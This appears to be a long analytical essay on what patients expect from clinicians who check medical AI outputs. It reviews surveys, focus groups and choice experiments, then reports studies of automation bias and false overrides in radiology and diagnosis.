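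This complaint affects patients as well, because a doctor can explain why she followed or rejected an AI finding but may have no idea why the software produced it. Two participants in the same German focus group disagreed about whether this matters. A 30-year-old would have little confidence in a doctor who passed on an AI result without knowing the reason for it, while a 50-year-old thought it unreasonable to expect a doctor of medicine to understand an algorithm. Both could want a named physician, but the younger participant would expect considerably more from the explanation.

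### Why a doctor's error is easier to accept

Koshmanova and colleagues found that the Liège patients accepted errors by physicians more readily than errors by AI. They suggest that this was because a physician can explain and justify a decision, and not necessarily because patients thought physicians were more accurate.

The paper gives no count or quotation for this finding, so it's impossible to say how many of the 16 patients felt this way or how strongly. Its explanation is based on patients who were more forgiving of doctors also stressing the need for an identifiable person. But the interview guide introduced errors with a question about who should be responsible for them, so patients would naturally have talked about the two together.

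If patients cared only about accuracy, they should become more forgiving of AI once it makes fewer errors than doctors do. But better software won't be enough to earn that forgiveness if they mainly want someone to answer for the error. The Liège finding is about how patients judge an error after it happens, not whether they would choose software or a radiologist beforehand. If software missed five cancers in a thousand scans and a radiologist missed eight, a patient could find the software's misses harder to forgive and still choose the software.

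Karger's groups suggest that both motives exist, in different people. Some of her participants did not object to AI whose workings nobody can inspect, as long as it had been proven to perform better. About as many did object and wanted to be able to reconstruct how the AI reached a result, partly to clear up misdiagnoses and assign responsibility.

Patients may also be more shocked by AI's mistakes simply because they expect a machine not to make them. Patients in Halle and Erlangen listed freedom from error among AI's main advantages, while a 72-year-old there said that doctors "are humans too" and make mistakes. One of Karger's participants wanted AI to be around 99% accurate, and much more than a few percent better than people, because human doctors have other abilities to make up for their errors. Another had noticed that people set much higher standards for technology than for themselves,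 and asked why "we are so strict with technology" but had no answer.

The questionnaire in the Liège study offers a little support for the idea that patients want someone answerable. Of 51 patients, 28 were unsure about using AI for their own diagnosis or unwilling to, and these 28 rated nine possible concerns. Accountability was a high concern for 48% of them and loss of human connection for 52%, a difference of about one person. More of them rated inaccurate diagnosis a moderate concern than a high one. But Koshmanova and colleagues describe the accountability item as covering both accountability and error, so a patient worried only about errors could also have rated it a high concern.

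Patients probably forgive doctors more easily than AI partly because they want someone to be answerable. But the Liège study does not show that they would accept more errors to have that. Experiments on blame are better suited to testing this because they can vary the error and who or what made it separately.

### Patients who want something else

Some patients would like the AI to check the doctor. A 57-year-old man in the kidney study thought it would help if software reminded his doctor that a blood value was abnormal, making a certain drug wrong for him. If the doctor prescribed it anyway, he said, "then it's a human error". Foresman and colleagues described a similar case in which a radiologist saw nothing on a scan for severe back pain, but the software found a herniated disc, which the radiologist then confirmed. Participants rated their comfort with this at 4.00 on average, and only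 the AI scribe scored higher.

These patients still want the doctor to have the final say, but they expect the software to catch the doctor's errors. A hospital that thinks only about how doctors check AI would overlook that expectation.

Fewer patients would let AI do more on its own. One of Karger's 34 participants preferred fully automated diagnosis in every case. A 71-year-old in Gundlack and colleagues' groups said they would believe a properly working AI over a doctor who disagreed with it, because even the best doctor can miss something or be unaware of the latest developments.

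Surveys suggest that support for AI working alone is less rare than it appears in group discussions. Up to 40% of respondents in Lewis and colleagues' survey may have supported cancer diagnosis by AI alone, depending on how many were neutral. Karger cites an online survey about skin tumours in which 41% of patients favoured AI working alone. People may find it easier to express this view in a survey than to defend it in a group where others want a doctor. The surveys also asked about different diseases and tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

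Others see no need to know that their doctor used AI at all. A Liège patient compared it to a plumber's tools, which he wouldn't ask about either. "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," he said. He was in the same focus group of four as the patient who insisted on having a physician behind the AI. The two views are compatible, since someone who is sure that the physician has taken charge has less reason to ask about the tools. But a third member of the group wanted to know about AI so they could refuse an intervention, and a patient in a separate interview wanted to know how far AI had influenced the physician's opinion. Most US adults in the Pew poll also wanted to be told.

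### When the doctor overrules a correct output

A false override occurs when a clinician rejects a correct AI output. For example, software might mark a tumour on a man's lung scan, and the radiologist might decide it is a scar after seeing in the man's record that he once had pneumonia in that part of the lung.

The radiologist made the final decision. She looked at the scan herself, considered the man's history and can explain her reasoning to him. She did almost everything patients ask for, but interpreting the scan in light of his history misled her. Patients also ask that someone watch over their care, and only that can still help him. If she orders another scan in three months, it will probably show that the spot has grown.

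As the kidney patient who spoke of "human error" recognized, a doctor with the final say can reject a correct warning as easily as a wrong one. When Karger asked participants whom they would trust if their physician doubted an AI diagnosis, only a minority trusted the physician without reservation. Most wanted a third opinion, and in the vast majority of cases they thought a physician had to give it or review the AI result again. Some participants in Halle and Erlangen also wanted a third opinion if the illness was serious or nobody could clearly explain the disagreement, and they did not want to have to settle it themselves.

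A third opinion protects the man with the lung tumour better than giving his radiologist the final say, because it doesn't assume that she is right. But he can only ask for one if he knows that she and the software disagreed. Physicians in Liège were divided about telling patients such things. A urologist said that doctors generally give patients one main line of reasoning and leave out discussions that might unsettle them, and a radiologist feared that mentioning AI would make reports less clear. A patient who doesn't want to hear about the doctor's tools gives up the chance to ask for a third opinion, probably without realising it.

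### When no doctor sees the case

Now suppose the hospital lets software read all lung scans first. The software clears the ones that look normal, and radiologists open only the rest. It misses the man's tumour and clears his scan.

No clinician has made a decision about this scan, verified the result or considered the patient's history. His family doctor can still watch over his care, and may notice that his cough isn't going away and order more tests. The hospital can also name a physician who is responsible for the software, but she has never seen his scan. She can explain why the hospital uses the software and how well it usually works, which may not be what the Liège patient meant when he asked for a physician behind it.

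If the software only changed the order in which radiologists read scans, clinicians could still meet all five demands. The man would have to wait longer, which can itself be dangerous, but a radiologist would eventually look at his scan.

In a survey of the UK public by Lewis and colleagues, 60% did not support AI alone making or ruling out a diagnosis of cancer. Software that clears tissue samples without a pathologist rules out cancer in this way. But respondents may have been thinking mainly of AI telling people that they have cancer, because the same statement covered both making and ruling out a diagnosis.

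One of the Basel patients was more willing to accept filtering. This patient expected a severe shortage of doctors within ten years and thought computers would have to help. The patient told Arbelaez Ossa's team that the computer "narrows the whole thing down and then the doctor has to come". This could mean that the computer shortens the list of possible diagnoses before the doctor sees each patient, and the doctor can still do everything patients ask for. It could also mean that the computer shortens the list of patients, so that some never see the doctor. The patient may not have noticed the difference.

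Researchers' scenarios can also hide it. In another of Foresman and colleagues' scenarios, software identifies a patient who should have an HIV test, and the clinician then offers it to her. Participants were fairly comfortable with this, with an average rating of 3.94. But they were considering a patient the software had flagged, not one it had wrongly missed, as the algorithm Obermeyer studied did with many Black patients.

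## Whether patients believe that clinicians will catch errors or demand that they do

Suppose the man whose lung scan no radiologist opened learns a year later that he has a tumour. He says he expected a doctor to look at the scan. He may mean that he assumed a doctor would look, which is a predictive expectation, a belief that someone will do something. Or he may mean that a doctor should have looked. That is a normative expectation, a demand that someone do something, and he has grounds for complaint if it is not met.

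R. Jay Wallace, in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), ties such demands to resentment and indignation. On his account, holding someone to an expectation means being liable to those feelings if she breaches it, or at least thinking they would be appropriate. A commuter who expects her train to be late is only predicting, and she won't resent the driver for arriving on time. Conversely, people can hold others to a standard while doubting that they will meet it. Margaret Urban Walker draws a similar distinction in *Moral Repair* (2006) between expecting that people will do something and expecting it of them.

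Katherine Hawley connects belief and demand in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014). She argues that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it, while distrusting them means holding the same belief without relying on them. The 29-year-old German patient who feared that doctors would sign off on AI results without checking was distrustful in this sense, and would presumably have told a pollster that doctors should check.

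Mistaken beliefs and demands also have different remedies. If a patient wrongly believes that a radiologist opens every scan, the hospital can correct her by explaining how it reads scans. If she demands that a radiologist open every scan, she learns from the explanation only that the hospital isn't doing so, and the hospital then has to change how it reads scans or persuade her that the demand is unreasonable. Evidence also affects beliefs and demands differently. A study showing that radiologists overlook half of the software's mistakes would refute a belief that they catch nearly all of them, but a patient could accept the study and still demand that they look harder.

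### How many people want a human check

Researchers measured this demand before AI scribes reached clinics. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) surveyed 229 patients awaiting a CT or MRI scan in Cologne in early 2020. On a scale from 1 to 5, the patients rated AI diagnosis 3.90 on average when a doctor supervised it and 1.64 when no one did. They also rated how capable doctors and AI were of making an accurate diagnosis, which is closer to a prediction than a demand. Those ratings differed much less, at 3.91 for doctors and 3.27 for AI, so the wish for supervision probably reflects more than a belief that doctors are more accurate.

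Lennartz and colleagues also asked whose diagnosis should prevail if the doctor and the AI disagreed. Two thirds of the patients chose the doctor, 2.6% chose the AI and about a quarter were undecided. The article's headline figure of 96% for the doctor excludes patients who were undecided or didn't answer.

The best recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. For each of eight tasks, respondents said whether they were open to AI doing it on its own, with a final review by a human, or not at all.

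| Task | Open if a human does a final review (%) | Open to AI on its own (%) | Not open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing scans | 60 | 6 | 26 |
| Taking notes at a visit | 56 | 13 | 23 |
| Ordering repeat prescriptions | 53 | 17 | 21 |
| Explaining test results | 53 | 8 | 31 |
| Translating | 52 | 26 | 12 |
| Diagnosis | 47 | 3 | 41 |
| Scheduling | 44 | 29 | 18 |
| Deciding insurance claims | 38 | 5 | 46 |

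Human review was the most common choice for every task except insurance claims. More people wanted it than were happy without it even for scheduling, where a mistake usually means little more than a wasted trip for the patient. But 41% rejected AI diagnosis altogether, so promising human review would not win them over.

Pew's wording specifies review by a human, who need not be a clinician. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't review what translation software told the patient, so the 52% who want translations reviewed are asking for someone bilingual, whom the software may be replacing.

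The West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults had similar results. Thompson reports that 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, and only 9% would want AI to decide without a doctor's review.

Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, found much higher numbers in Australia. Of their 275 respondents, 88.0% agreed that they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed an AI summary of a consultation before sharing it with them. 90.9% agreed that clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of AI outputs, while 1.1% disagreed. The average answer to the second statement was 1.53 on a scale from −2 to +2, where +2 was the strongest agreement.

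The Australian sample was small, young and very well educated. Of the respondents, 71% had a university degree and 94% rated their technology skills as intermediate or advanced. They also only had to agree with a statement that most people would find reasonable, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The Australian figures are therefore weaker evidence than Pew's about how many people make this demand.

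The answers to these questions are better evidence of what kind of expectation patients have, because the statement about responsibility contains the word "should". Comfort may be only a preference. An airline passenger may be more comfortable in a window seat without thinking the airline wrongs her by giving her an aisle seat. On Wallace's account, the direct test would be to ask people how they would feel if they learned that the doctor had skipped the review. None of these questions does that, though at least one of the Mayo patients described checking as the doctor's duty.

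### Why Pew finds discomfort and Gallup finds comfort

In the same June survey, Pew Research Center found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Gallup's 56% seems to contradict this.

Gallup's 56% is probably higher than Pew's 30% mainly because Gallup's question included a doctor who could step in, while Pew's comfort question described no safeguard. In other Gallup results, comfort with AI reviewing medical images was 53% when a doctor could override it and 13% when no doctor was involved, according to Thompson. That 40-point difference is larger than the 26-point gap between the Gallup and Pew figures.

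The wording of an earlier version of Pew's question may have made people more uncomfortable. IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023) describes it as asking about a provider who "relied on" AI to do things like diagnose disease, and a doctor who relies on AI sounds like one who doesn't check it. In that survey, 60% were uncomfortable, the same as in 2026, and 39% were comfortable. The comfortable share was down to 30% in 2026, but much of the drop may come from how Pew counted undecided people rather than from lost confidence, because 10% said they were not sure in 2026 and the earlier figures include no such group.

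Pew's respondents were less opposed to AI when a human would review its work. Half were open to AI making a diagnosis, nearly all of them only with a human review. Since 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their diagnosis and treatment, at least a tenth must have been both open and uncomfortable, assuming that everyone answered both questions. It isn't irrational to be both, since many people are open to an operation but uncomfortable about it.

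Pew and Gallup also described different safeguards. Pew described a human who "does a final review", while Gallup described a doctor who "can" change or override the decision but may never do so. A hospital where doctors approve AI diagnoses without reading them would meet Gallup's condition but not Pew's.

Respondents may not have noticed the difference between a doctor who reviews the case and one who only could. Gallup also asked about a doctor who reviews the images and makes the decision with some help from AI. It found that 52% were comfortable with this, compared with 53% when AI reviewed the images and the doctor could override it. For medication decisions, the figures were 45% and 49%. If respondents distinguished sharply between the two arrangements, the first should have been clearly more popular.

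Respondents may have assumed that a doctor who can override an AI's decision would review it first. Journalists seem to make the same assumption. Gallup summarises the finding as greater comfort when providers "can override AI decisions", while Vaidya's *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* says that providers can "review and override" them. If respondents read the question this way, part of the 56% depends on a prediction that doctors will review the AI's decisions. A hospital that cites the figure to support an override button would be relying on that prediction being true.

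### What people would give up for a human check

People answering a survey can ask for human review without giving anything up. In a discrete choice experiment, they have to weigh it against other benefits. Participants choose repeatedly between two imaginary services that differ in several ways at once, such as speed, accuracy and whether a doctor is involved. Researchers can then estimate from many such choices how much each feature matters to participants.

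Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a worrying rash. In the scenario, a booth at a medical facility photographs the rash and AI makes an initial diagnosis. Each participant saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The researchers randomly varied the AI's performance, its training data, three kinds of official approval, and whether a clinician was present.

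Participants were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. They were 32.5 points more likely to choose one when the AI was better than a specialist than when it was worse than a general practitioner. Approval by the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, added 11.1 points. In Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now*, one of the researchers concludes that performance mattered more to participants than having a human in the loop.

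That conclusion depends on how good the AI is to begin with. Few hospitals would knowingly offer AI that is worse than a general practitioner. Matching a general practitioner adds 19.1 points, but going from there to better than a specialist adds only another 13.4, which is too little to make up for losing the clinician. So when the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, the average participant seems to have valued the clinician more than a large further improvement in the software. This calculation is rough because the study estimated each feature's effect separately and did not test particular combinations.

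The experiment described the clinician only as "present during the visit". Bracic and colleagues meant this to represent oversight, but participants may have wanted a clinician there to talk to about the rash or to prescribe a cream. The experiment can't show how much people would give up for a check they never see, such as a radiologist reading their scan in another building.

In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 people eligible for screening to make a series of choices between screening programmes. AI could assist both radiologists, replace one of them, filter out very low-risk scans so that no specialist examined them, or read all the scans alone.

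On average, participants would accept AI in place of one radiologist if their results came 10 days sooner. They would want results 21 days sooner if AI filtered the scans, and 39 days sooner if it worked alone. Results currently take about 14 days, so even immediate results wouldn't be enough in the last two cases. By the study's estimates, even replacing software that outperforms three quarters of radiologists with software that outperforms all of them wouldn't fully make up for having no human reader.

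Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Pearce and colleagues identified three patterns in the answers. Accuracy mattered most to 40% of participants, who showed no significant aversion to AI working alone. Another 42% were strongly averse to it. Dividing that group's dislike of AI alone by its dislike of waiting gives more than 100 days, which in practice means only that they would not accept AI alone in exchange for a shorter wait. The remaining 18%, who were older on average, cared most about who owned the software and who was represented in its training data, but they also objected to AI replacing radiologists.

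So many people would almost never give up this demand, while a similar number hold it only weakly. The demand is mainly to keep at least one human reader. Going from two radiologists to one lowered predicted participation by 5.3% among people who had been screened before. But 12% of the whole sample said they would not take part in any of the AI programmes they had chosen, which would mean going without screening altogether. People may well behave differently when they receive a real invitation.

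Only 21% of the participants knew beforehand that two radiologists read each mammogram, so most had not been counting on the second reader. Once the survey told them about it, they treated losing a reader as equivalent to 10 days, which suggests that people can come to demand a check they did not expect.

Participants in other experiments generally gave accuracy a lot of weight. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments and found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 situations covered. But the experiments included chatbots and smartwatches, and some surveyed doctors instead of patients. A feature's apparent importance also depends on the range the researchers offer, as the rash experiment shows. By contrast, *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health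 Care* cites an earlier study by Longoni and Bonezzi in which most people preferred a human provider even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. Those participants were choosing between a human and AI, so the result is weak evidence about preferences for a human who checks AI.

No study seems to have measured how much patients would pay for a human to check AI's work. All the visits in the rash experiment cost the same, and Pearce and colleagues left out cost because Australian screening is free. *Robot-assisted surgery and artificial intelligence-based tumour diagnostics* did include willingness to pay, but respondents who had chosen a radiologist were pricing a second opinion from AI, and nearly a third of them would pay nothing for it. Hospitals would like to know whether patients would pay for a radiologist to check AI's diagnosis, since the radiologist's time is the expensive part.

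### What patients think will happen

Surveys of what patients predict are rarer, and the most relevant one is getting old. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) surveyed 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023. It found that 57.7% had low trust that their health care system would make sure an AI tool did not harm them, and 65.8% had low trust that it would use AI responsibly. Low trust meant choosing one of the two lower answers on a scale from 1 ("not true") to 4 ("very true"), so some of the 57.7% may have been doubtful rather than convinced that nobody would protect them.

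The newer surveys here don't repeat the 2023 question and mostly ask for predictions about the technology. In 2026, Pew Research Center found that 29% of US adults thought AI would make diagnoses more accurate, 24% thought it would make them less accurate, and 31% were not sure. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis. These results can't replace the 2023 figure, because people who expect AI to make mistakes may still expect their doctors to catch them.

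The 2023 question was about the health system, which patients may trust much less than their own doctor. In Singapore, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* found that 50% of respondents had a lot of trust in physicians and 32% had a lot of trust in the health care system. About half also feared that AI would cause unintentional harm. Respondents who trusted physicians but feared AI could have thought physicians would prevent the harm, but the survey's questions on trust were about physicians in general.

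Patients interviewed for *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* were generally positive about radiologists using AI because they trusted them to use it appropriately. A woman in her eighties in England was sure that her consultant "wouldn't suggest it unless he thought it was something helpful for me". This is a prediction about which tools her doctor would choose, and a doctor who chooses good software can still miss its mistakes.

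No survey cited here measured how likely people think their own doctor is to notice when AI is wrong, so the share of patients who overestimate their protection is unknown. The available figures suggest that many Americans want a check on AI and doubt that their health system will protect them, which is distrust in Hawley's sense, but none of the surveys measured both attitudes in the same people.

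The difference between the two kinds of expectation also affects how a hospital should respond to low trust. Nong and Platt recommend better communication and investment in making organisations trustworthy, but communication helps only if patients are too pessimistic about a system that does protect them. If their distrust is justified, the hospital needs the investment. People who had experienced discrimination in healthcare had 43% lower odds of trusting the system to protect them from AI harm, and some of them have good reason for doubt after the algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Knowing that AI can make treatment recommendations to doctors was not significantly associated with trust, so a leaflet explaining what AI does might not change much.

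### A check the patient doesn't know is needed

Most patients can't predict how a doctor will check AI in their own care, because they don't know whether any is used. Pew Research Center's August 2026 report found that 16% of US adults said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% weren't sure. Some of the 37% are probably wrong, since about half of the primary care doctors in the West Health-Gallup survey had used AI to write notes or review results.

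Patients may not be able to tell from reading a summary whether AI wrote it. Zhou and colleagues showed respondents two summaries of the same consultation, one by a doctor and one by AI. Only 53.8% correctly identified the AI summary, little better than chance. Those who explained their choice mostly mentioned tone and style, and 70.9% said they would prefer to receive the AI version.

A patient who doesn't know about the AI can still expect something of her doctor. She may never have thought about which machine analyses her blood, but she assumes that the result in her record is hers and is right. Walker calls this unreflective reliance default trust. She has no particular check in mind, so her trust is hardly a prediction that the doctor will compare an AI note with memories of the visit. But the demand behind it covers whatever the clinic uses. If the note says she has no allergies and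 she later reacts to a drug, she can reasonably complain that somebody should have checked, even if she only then learns that software wrote it.

If she doesn't know, she can't ask about the note beforehand or offer to read it herself. This may be part of why 72% of US adults consider it very or extremely important to be told. Pew Research Center also asked about particular tasks, and found that 81% wanted to know if AI analysed their scans, 72% if it took notes and 56% even if it only scheduled their appointments. The demand to be told is therefore strongest where an undetected error could do the most damage.

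Telling patients that AI is used in their care would not satisfy all of them. In the same survey, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 53% felt they had little or no say. Among people who knew that a provider had used AI, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how it was used. Patients who read a waiting-room notice that the clinic uses AI would learn that the AI's output needs to be checked, but not whether anyone checks it.

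If the notice also says that a professional oversees the AI, patients may act on that information. In the experiment reported in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, participants who read that a healthcare professional oversaw an AI device had 47% higher odds of intending to use it and 25% lower odds of saying they would seek a second opinion. This response is sensible if the professional catches most of the device's errors, but if she rarely does, some patients will have given up the one check they could have arranged themselves because they read that the device had oversight.

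## What catching an AI error takes and how often clinicians do it

A patient who skips a second opinion because a professional oversees the AI is relying on that professional to notice the AI's errors. The professional can do so only if several conditions are met, and in experiments at least one of them often isn't.

### The five steps

Suppose a man slips on an icy pavement and lands on his hand. Software in the emergency department reads his X-ray and reports no fracture, but he has broken the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist near the thumb. Five things have to happen for the emergency doctor to catch this error:

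1. The software's report reaches her.
2. She has information that doesn't come from the software, such as the X-ray itself and the tenderness below the man's thumb.
3. She notices that the report and the tenderness don't fit together.
4. She judges correctly that the software is wrong, although a sprain could also explain the pain.
5. She acts in time, by splinting the wrist before he goes home.

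If a clinician succeeded at each step nine times out of ten after succeeding at the earlier ones, she would catch 59% of such errors. She could therefore be good at every step and still miss about two in five.

Sometimes clinicians have no output to check, as when a sepsis alert never fires. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how doctors perform with AI, describes an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using before anyone independent had evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes.

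A clinician who sees the output may still have nothing to compare it with, like the doctor who works from the same incomplete record as the dosing software. Or the information may exist but take too long to find. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. The emergency doctor can check a wrist in seconds by pressing on it, but there is no equally quick test for an AI summary of a long hospital record.

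People can also look straight at the evidence and not see it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for small lumps in the lung. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average lump, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it while looking for lumps. Software that marks one part of a scan may narrow a radiologist's attention in the same way, though the experiment didn't test that.

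AI can also make doctors more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI result. They sometimes changed their score because the AI had flagged something they'd overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

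A doctor who notices a conflict with the AI still has to work out which of them is right. About 88% of the Epic model's alerts were false alarms, so a nurse who assumes an alert is wrong will usually be correct, but she will occasionally ignore a patient who is developing sepsis, which is a false override.

Finally, a correct judgement can come too late. If a radiologist opens the man's X-ray the next morning and sees the fracture, someone still has to reach him and get him back to the hospital. With sepsis, a delay that long could kill the patient.

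### When checking does more harm than good

A clinician who reviews AI outputs can accept wrong ones and reject correct ones. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and she catches 60% of these errors, which leaves 20. If she also rejects 2% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 19 errors, for a total of 39, which is fewer than the 50 there would be without review. But if she rejects 4% of the correct outputs, she adds 38 errors, and the total rises to 58, which is more than there would be without review.

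The same calculation works for any numbers. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the clinician catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she overrides. After her review, the share of cases that are wrong is

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Without her it is *p*. The two are equal when

*f* = *pd* / (1 − *p*)

This is the break-even false override rate. Review reduces errors only if the clinician overrides correct outputs less often than this.

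| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Break-even false override rate if the clinician catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

The more accurate the software is, the fewer correct outputs a clinician can reject before her overrides do more harm than good. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, the limit is about six correct outputs in 1,000.

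For simplicity, the formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that a clinician who rejects a wrong output always replaces it with the right answer, and that one who rejects a right output always ends up with a wrong one. It leaves out the time the clinician spends reviewing. It also compares review with acting on the AI's output unchecked, rather than with care that doesn't use AI.

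The least realistic assumption is that all errors are equally harmful. A doctor who wrongly rejects a report of no fracture puts a healthy wrist in a splint for a week or two, while a missed scaphoid fracture can do lasting damage. If the errors she catches are ten times as harmful as the ones she adds, the break-even rate is ten times as high, or about 6% for software that is wrong in 1% of cases. The break-even rate falls if the errors she adds are the more harmful ones, as when she dismisses correct warnings of cancer.

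*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that report both how many errors reviewers catch and how many they add. It used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A first reader, either AI or one of five radiologists, marked anything suspicious, and then one of four other radiologists reviewed the marks and made the final decision. The second readers also had the mammograms, which gave them ample independent information to check the marks against.

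The published counts combine AI and human first readers. Of 1,760 first readings, 446 were wrong. The second readers corrected 213 of these (48%) but also overturned 68 of the 1,314 correct readings (5.2%), so errors fell from 446 to 301. Because a quarter of the first readings were wrong, the second readers would have had to overturn about 16% of the correct ones to cancel out their corrections.

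If radiologists caught errors and overturned correct readings at the same rates with software that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would raise the number of errors from 50 to 75 per 1,000 readings. This isn't a forecast, because they would probably overturn fewer correct readings if the software were more accurate. But it means a hospital can't take a reviewer's success with poor software as evidence that she'll improve on good software.

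The totals also combine types of error that the radiologists caught at different rates. They removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly, and the paper's abstract attributes all 13 of those marks to the AI. Among the AI's false alarms, radiologists corrected 63% of the marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless lumps. Most of the cancers in the study were lumps, so a false mark on a lump was presumably much harder to dismiss.

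### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

In most experiments on automation bias, researchers plant errors in the AI's advice and count how many doctors accept them. In the newest, a simulation at Ankara University, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases where the patient had cancer, these trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Trainees in their last two years were hardly affected, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

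Experience doesn't always protect doctors this well. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists correctly scored 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% and 19.8%.

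The two studies' results may differ because the Ankara trainees read a written description of each scan, while Dratsch's radiologists interpreted real images. The wrong estimates in Ankara were also off by at least 33 percentage points, which an experienced reader of such reports could spot easily. The senior trainees did spot the errors, and their confidence in the AI fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale when it was wrong, while the junior trainees' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

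Neither study included readings without AI, so the gap in doctors' performance between right and wrong advice reflects both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice. Some of the junior trainees might have done just as badly on their own.

Studies that do include unaided readings still find harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. They found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they read alone, but only 39% when they read with the AI, apparently because they took the absence of a mark as reassurance. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately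 included many AI errors, but it directly tested whether readers find cancers that the software misses, as patients hope their doctors will.

Doctors are especially likely to accept a wrong AI answer when it comes with evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology with CORA, a system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each one, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

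CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's cited sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomize the citations, so physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it in the sources. Still, citations are partly meant to let doctors check the AI, and in these cases checking them was associated with being misled.

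Hospitals also cannot assume that a course on AI will solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

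Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians probably never saw the errors. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, though clearly not enough to prevent the drop in scores.

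Bad advice from a colleague may mislead doctors as easily as bad advice from AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to AI or to a human expert, and it reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Sossavi's second readers were more critical of the AI. Their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from AI as when an equally right or wrong one came from a radiologist. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to follow advice when unsure.

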